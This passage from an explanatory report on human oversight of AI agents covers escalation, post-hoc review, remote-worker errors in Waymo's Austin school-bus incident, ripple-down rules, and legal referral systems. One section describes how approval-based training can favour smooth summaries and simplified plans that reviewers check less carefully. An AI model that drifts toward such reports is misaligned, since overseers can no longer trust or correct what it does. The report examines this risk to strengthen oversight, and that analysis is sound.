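Shahid and colleagues also require systems to distinguish silence from a deliberate decision to abstain. If a pharmacist replies "I shouldn't decide this," the agent can look for someone with more authority. If the pharmacist hasn't replied because they are at lunch, the agent may only need to wait.

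### Review after the fact

When an agent has to act without an answer, a person can still review the decision later. The review can correct a wrong dose before the next one is due, or change the default before the next evacuee arrives, though it can't undo a seizure. Reviewers should start with the unanswered questions, since no human has looked at those cases. CHAP supports this review with a log that participants can add to but not rewrite, so the original entry stays even when someone reverses an action. If a person changes an agent's draft, the log records the change and the reason.

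A company can also review a fallback before relying on it. CHAP has a "shadow" mode, which records an agent's output without delivering it. The pharmacy could use this mode on ordinary days to record what its agent would have done if no pharmacist had answered, then compare that with the pharmacists' decisions. This would reveal bad defaults for common cases, but not how the agent would handle a disaster unlike anything in the records.

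Later review also depends on people pointing out what matters. The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's staff met regulators and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the pullover. Quinn Emanuel's review found that they did not say aloud that the car had dragged the woman, although the evidence did not establish that they intended to mislead anyone. Fortune reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. An incident report should describe what the system did before its fallback began separately from what the fallback did, so that reviewers don't have to learn about the fallback's actions from a video.

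## How good are the human answers, and how do they become rules?

Asking a person helps only if that person judges the case better than the system would. The calculations for the refill agent used illustrative error rates for the pharmacist of 2 per cent, or 20 per cent for strange cases. Measured rates for novel cases are scarce, because someone has to establish the right answer before scoring a reviewer against it. In January 2026, one of Waymo's remote workers gave a wrong answer, and the results were captured on video.

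### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, but there was no crash.

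The car detected its uncertainty, stopped, sent a human a short, specific question, and waited, which is most of what a deferring system should do. The rule was also clear, and the only error was in the human's answer.

Three weeks later Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote workers, and all seven said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The incident does count against the strongest version of the claim, Zoox's assurance that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo had promised less, writing that its software "can also reject" suggestions when it determines that doing so is appropriate.

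A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a wall across it. But the worker in Michigan supplied a fact rather than a path, and given that fact, the car's ordinary rules presumably allowed it to go. To reject the answer, the car would have had to rely on its own assessment of the question it had just sent to the worker. This safeguard is therefore weakest in the cases a system defers, because those are the ones it can't assess well.

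The car could still have given its own evidence some weight. Suppose it was 90 per cent sure that the signals were on, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

A one-in-three chance of passing a loading school bus is far too high when the car could wait a little longer instead. It should have stayed where it was and got a second answer from someone else. A second "No" from a worker whose mistakes were independent of the first worker's would cut the chance to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented. If the car had been only 50 per cent sure before the first answer, it would have had better reason to accept that answer.

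Markey's office also asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. This worker was in Michigan. Waymo requires only a local licence from its overseas workers, who make up half of its remote staff. The company reports an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US workers, which is too short to matter much when the bus is standing still, although a bad connection could be far slower. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

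### Why strange cases are hard for people too

A reviewer usually knows only what the system sends, and the system chooses what to send based on its own interpretation of the case. If the refill agent asks whether to approve an early refill but leaves out the customer's trip abroad, the pharmacist will probably refuse. A system that has misinterpreted a case is likely to omit the fact that would have corrected the mistake. Reviewers therefore need the original message and record as well as the agent's summary, and enough time to read them.

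Reviewers also have little practice with such cases. A pharmacist may have filled 50,000 prescriptions without meeting a flood evacuee whose clinic has flooded. Drawing on years of collecting rules from medical experts, Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that experts' answers become "rather speculative" when the data fall outside their experience. An expert may still do better than the system, but a confident tone is poor evidence of that.

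When several reviewers judge the same cases, their disagreements can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. If two pharmacists give opposite answers to 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15 per cent. DelegationBench's three annotators disagreed on almost half of its 156 scenarios. If every scenario had one right answer, at least 84 of their 468 judgments, or 18 per cent, were wrong. The true rate could be higher, because annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

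If the rules leave a case unsettled, two reviewers can disagree about it without either making an error. A company that occasionally gives the same strange case to two reviewers will learn which cases its staff find difficult, but it will have to ask them for their reasons to find out whether they lacked a fact or a policy.

### Do agents wear down their reviewers' skills?

Reviewers may get less practice as agents take over routine work. In August 2026 Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator practises the work less and follows it less closely, and so is less prepared to step in when the machine fails. Reviewers of novel cases are in this position, because the agent handles the ordinary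 cases and passes on the difficult ones.

To support the argument, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study in several medical centres suggesting that doctors may lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, and reports from programmers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to check.

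None of this directly measures how well people decide the cases that an agent escalates. In an observational study, something other than the AI may have changed over the same period. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from a pharmacist's judgment about a dose, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own attention. The argument also applies to some arrangements more than others. A programmer who approves an agent's work all day may stop practising altogether, while a pharmacist who receives ten hard cases a day and still serves customers at the counter may keep their skills. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in this setting is unknown.

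Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing.

Their more worrying point is that careless approvals can weaken later reviews. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and simplified plans, which the next reviewer will check even less carefully. The same can happen without retraining if a company turns a careless approval into a rule.

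Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list suit a pharmacy well. Pharmacists could regularly handle requests without the agent to keep up their knowledge of the work. They could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so it doesn't sway them. The company could plant cases with known answers and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate staff. They also acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

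### Attaching an answer to the rule that failed

If the company keeps a reviewer's answer, the agent need not ask the same question again, but it has to decide which later cases count as the same. Compton and colleagues developed ripple-down rules to handle this problem in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that developers had expected a long analysis at the start to produce a complete set of rules, and had given little thought to maintenance. Ripple-down rules are instead designed on the assumption that the set is incomplete and that experts will correct it while people are using it.

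Each rule has a condition, a conclusion and the stored case that led an expert to write it. When the system gets a new case wrong, the expert adds an exception to the failed rule without changing the rule itself. The system lists the differences between the new case and the one stored with the failed rule, and the expert picks those that justify a different conclusion. The system then stores the new case with the exception. It checks the exception only for cases that have followed the same path through the rules, so the correction can't change decisions on other cases.

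The expert only has to explain why one case should be decided differently from another, not state a complete policy. Medical experts used the method to build PEIRS, a large system for interpreting pathology reports, without a specialist engineer and while the laboratory was already using the system. In a later version of the method, a new rule has to exclude every stored case to which it would wrongly apply. Experts usually managed this after looking at two or three of those cases.

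A traveller has three weeks' supply of a listed anti-seizure drug and flies abroad tomorrow for six weeks. If the agent escalates the refill request and a pharmacist approves it, the exception belongs under the rule that refuses early refills. The case already stored with that rule might be a customer who had four weeks of blood-pressure tablets left and wanted more because they happened to be passing the shop. The list of differences between the two cases would include the drug, the trip, the departure date, the length of the absence and the remaining supply.

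The pharmacist could define the exception in several ways. The table shows how three versions would apply to two later customers, who both take a listed drug and have three weeks' supply left.

| The agent approves an early refill if the customer ... | Ana takes a different listed drug and leaves in three days for five weeks | Ben is going away for the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| takes this drug, leaves tomorrow and will be away for six weeks | Refuses | Refuses |
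| takes a listed drug and is about to travel | Approves | Approves |
| takes a listed drug that will run out before they return | Approves | Refuses |

Ana needs the refill and Ben doesn't. The first version of the rule is too narrow because it would send Ana away, and the second is too broad because it would let anyone with a weekend trip collect extra tablets. All three versions fit the pharmacist's answer equally well, so the agent can't tell from a bare "yes" which to adopt. It should ask the pharmacist which facts decided the matter.

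The stored case doesn't reveal the second version's flaw, because that customer wasn't travelling. Compton and colleagues let experts add hypothetical cases as well as real ones, so the agent could describe Ben's case to the pharmacist before adopting the exception. Once the program has stored that case as a refusal, it can reject any exception that would approve him. The third version has a different problem, because it depends on comparing the day the tablets run out with the day the customer returns, and it may be that no record contains that comparison until somebody thinks of it.

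Making an exception too broad is usually more dangerous than making it too narrow, because the agent stops asking and nobody notices the bad approvals. A narrow exception leads to extra questions, provided that the agent escalates near misses. An agent using plain ripple-down rules wouldn't escalate them, so Ana's request would fall back to the refusal rule and she would leave without her drug.

### Warning when a familiar rule meets an unusual case

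Compton and colleagues added a warning system they call prudence. For every path through the rules, the program records the values that have occurred for each item of data, including items that no rule mentions, or just the highest and lowest values if the item is a number. If a new case follows that path with a value outside the record, the program gives its conclusion but flags it for an expert to check. If the expert agrees with the conclusion, the program adds the value to the record. Otherwise the expert writes an exception.

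Their opening example, which may be apocryphal, is an expert system that concludes from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant, because nobody had given it the rule that only women become pregnant. With prudence, the program would detect that every earlier patient diagnosed by the same rules was female, and refer the case to a person. Like the detectors for image classifiers, this is a test for unfamiliar inputs, but it compares a case only with others that the same rules have decided.

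They tested the method on 21,822 sets of thyroid results with 60 possible interpretations, starting with no rules. When experts corrected only the errors that the program flagged, it flagged 86 per cent of its errors. It misinterpreted 2.8 per cent of all cases, so unflagged errors made up 0.4 per cent of cases. It also gave needless warnings on about 15 per cent of cases, so roughly one warning in seven was for a real error. When experts corrected every error, the program flagged 92 per cent of its errors.

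The method did worse on games. It missed 19 per cent of errors on chess endings and 28 per cent on tic-tac-toe, where the significance of a cross in one square depends on what is in the others. Prudence checks each value separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. This caused most of the missed thyroid errors that the researchers examined, in which several slightly abnormal results together indicated a different diagnosis.

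The "expert" in these tests was a program that used rules from a machine-learning system, and an older expert system had supplied the right answers for the thyroid cases. So the results show how well prudence finds a system's errors when the reviewer is always right. In an earlier study, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program flagged every error, but it also gave needless warnings on about 40 per cent of cases. The expert said most of these were easy to dismiss and that simple rules could have prevented them.

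The refill agent could use prudence if its records had the right fields. The first pregnant customer to reach the approval rule would trigger a warning, as long as the record had a field for pregnancy and the agent filled it in from her message. A field for employment would likewise produce a warning about a new job. Prudence would also help with new exceptions. The exception for the traveller starts with a record of one case, so almost any later traveller would differ in age, drug or destination and trigger a warning, and a pharmacist would check the first few decisions closely. The warnings would become rarer as more of the exception's decisions proved correct.

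### Courts that refer their questions

Legal systems have long required some officials to refer doubtful questions elsewhere. The French revolutionaries distrusted judges, and in 1790 they forbade courts to make general regulations and required them to ask the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. This design is appealing because the people who wrote a rule have the best claim to settle what it means.

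Referring questions to the legislature proved cumbersome. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, presented to the lower house in September 1798, gave a committee's findings on a question from the Tribunal de cassation, the country's highest court. The court had asked about the meaning and effects of several articles of a law passed in January 1794. The law was by then more than four years old, although it is unclear how long the question had been waiting. A legislature has other business and must find a majority for an answer, as it does for a new law, while the people in the dispute wait.

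The Civil Code of 1804, by contrast, exposed a judge to prosecution for refusing to decide a case because the law was silent or obscure. The title of Yves Hufteau's 1965 study, listed in Bibliographie numérique d'histoire du droit's *Référé législatif*, dates the referral system from 1790 to 1837. That year, France passed a law on the authority of the highest court's rulings after a second appeal in the same case, which left a court to settle such disagreements.

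In the European Union, a court answers such questions from the start. If a case depends on an unclear point of EU law, a national court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and lower courts may do so. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court then applies the answer and decides the case, which this report calls asking rather than escalating.

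A national court of last instance need not refer a question to the Court of Justice if that Court has already answered it, or if the answer is obvious beyond reasonable doubt. In its 1982 CILFIT judgment, the Court added that the national judges must be convinced that courts in other member states, and the Court of Justice itself, would find the answer equally obvious. This guards against judges mistaking their own reading for the only one. But the judges must still predict for themselves whether other courts would disagree, so a court that is confidently wrong won't refer the question.

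The drawback of these references is delay. Proceedings on them took 16.9 months on average in 2025, slightly less than the 17.2 months in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). National courts sent 580 references that stayed with the Court of Justice and another 65 that went to the General Court, a lower EU court. The Court of Justice received 889 cases of all types and closed 774, so its backlog grew from 1,207 to 1,322, about 20 months' work at that pace.

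The transfer to the General Court is one way to relieve a busy reviewer. It covers six technical areas, such as value added tax and compensation for delayed passengers. The statistics also show that one unclear rule can produce many questions at once. Italian courts sent 110 references, far more than any other country's courts, largely because of doubts about which countries count as safe to return asylum seekers to.

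In return, one answer can settle a question for courts across the Union. Ovádek, in *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union*, notes that the Court's best-known decisions began as references from national courts, including *Costa v ENEL* (1964), which established that EU law takes priority over conflicting national law. That ruling has guided judges for six decades, though nobody can count the disputes it has prevented. Yet referrals have increased over time in most countries. An agent's rate of asking can provably fall to zero when its reviewer follows a fixed and learnable policy, but legislatures keep passing new laws that raise new questions.

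An evacuee who needs a drug tonight can't wait 17 months, or even a day. The pharmacist on duty should therefore decide what this evacuee gets, and the company should decide later, with more care, how the agent should treat the next evacuee.

### Who may set a precedent?

A person can be allowed to decide one case without being allowed to set the rule for all similar ones. Waymo's worker in Michigan could answer a question about one bus, and it would have been much worse if the answer had led every car to treat such a bus as having no active signals. A pharmacist's decision could apply only to one customer until a chief pharmacist or a small panel adopts it as a precedent. Whoever adopts it should not gain from a particular answer, which would rule out a branch manager with a sales target.

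Extra care is worthwhile because a precedent repeats a good or bad judgment in every case it covers. Suppose 400 evacuees arrive with the same problem and a pharmacist has a 20 per cent chance of getting such a case wrong. If pharmacists decide every request separately, with independent errors, about 80 go wrong. If one pharmacist's answer becomes the rule for all 400, the expected number is still 80, but with a four-in-five chance of no errors and a one-in-five chance of 400. If three pharmacists consider the first case independently and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong rule falls to 10.4 per cent and the expected number of errors to about 42. The two extra reviews, which might take a few minutes each, prevent 38 mistakes on average. They would prevent fewer if the three pharmacists had the same training and blind spots.

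Precedents will sometimes conflict, as when one pharmacist accepts a legible label from an evacuee and another insists on a call to a doctor. The agent can list the differences between the two cases, as in ripple-down rules, and ask the pharmacists which ones mattered. It shouldn't simply follow the more recent decision or the one that lets it finish the task. If the second drug was more dangerous, for example, both decisions stand and the rule gains an exception. If neither pharmacist can name a relevant difference, the conflict is real and somebody senior has to choose. Until then, a pharmacist has to decide each new case.

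Mistaken precedents become harder to find once the agent stops asking about the cases they cover, so the company has to sample those cases and check them. Ripple-down rules protect stored cases from any later change, which preserves bad decisions as well as good ones. If a pharmacist wrongly approved a refill and the program stored that case, the program would later reject a correct rule that refused the refill. Someone with authority must therefore be able to change the stored answer. If the company records the precedent behind every decision, pharmacists can also find and contact the customers affected by the mistake.

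A sound rule can also fail when something around it changes. Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses. In August 2025, a software update changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove past its flashing lights. Waymo's fix gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way, and every affected car had it by 17 November. A pharmacy could catch some faults like this by rerunning its stored cases whenever it changes a rule or the model behind the agent.

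The remote worker's wrong answer in Austin came eight weeks after that remedy and had a different immediate cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road-safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo installed it. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and schools are closed for much of the summer.
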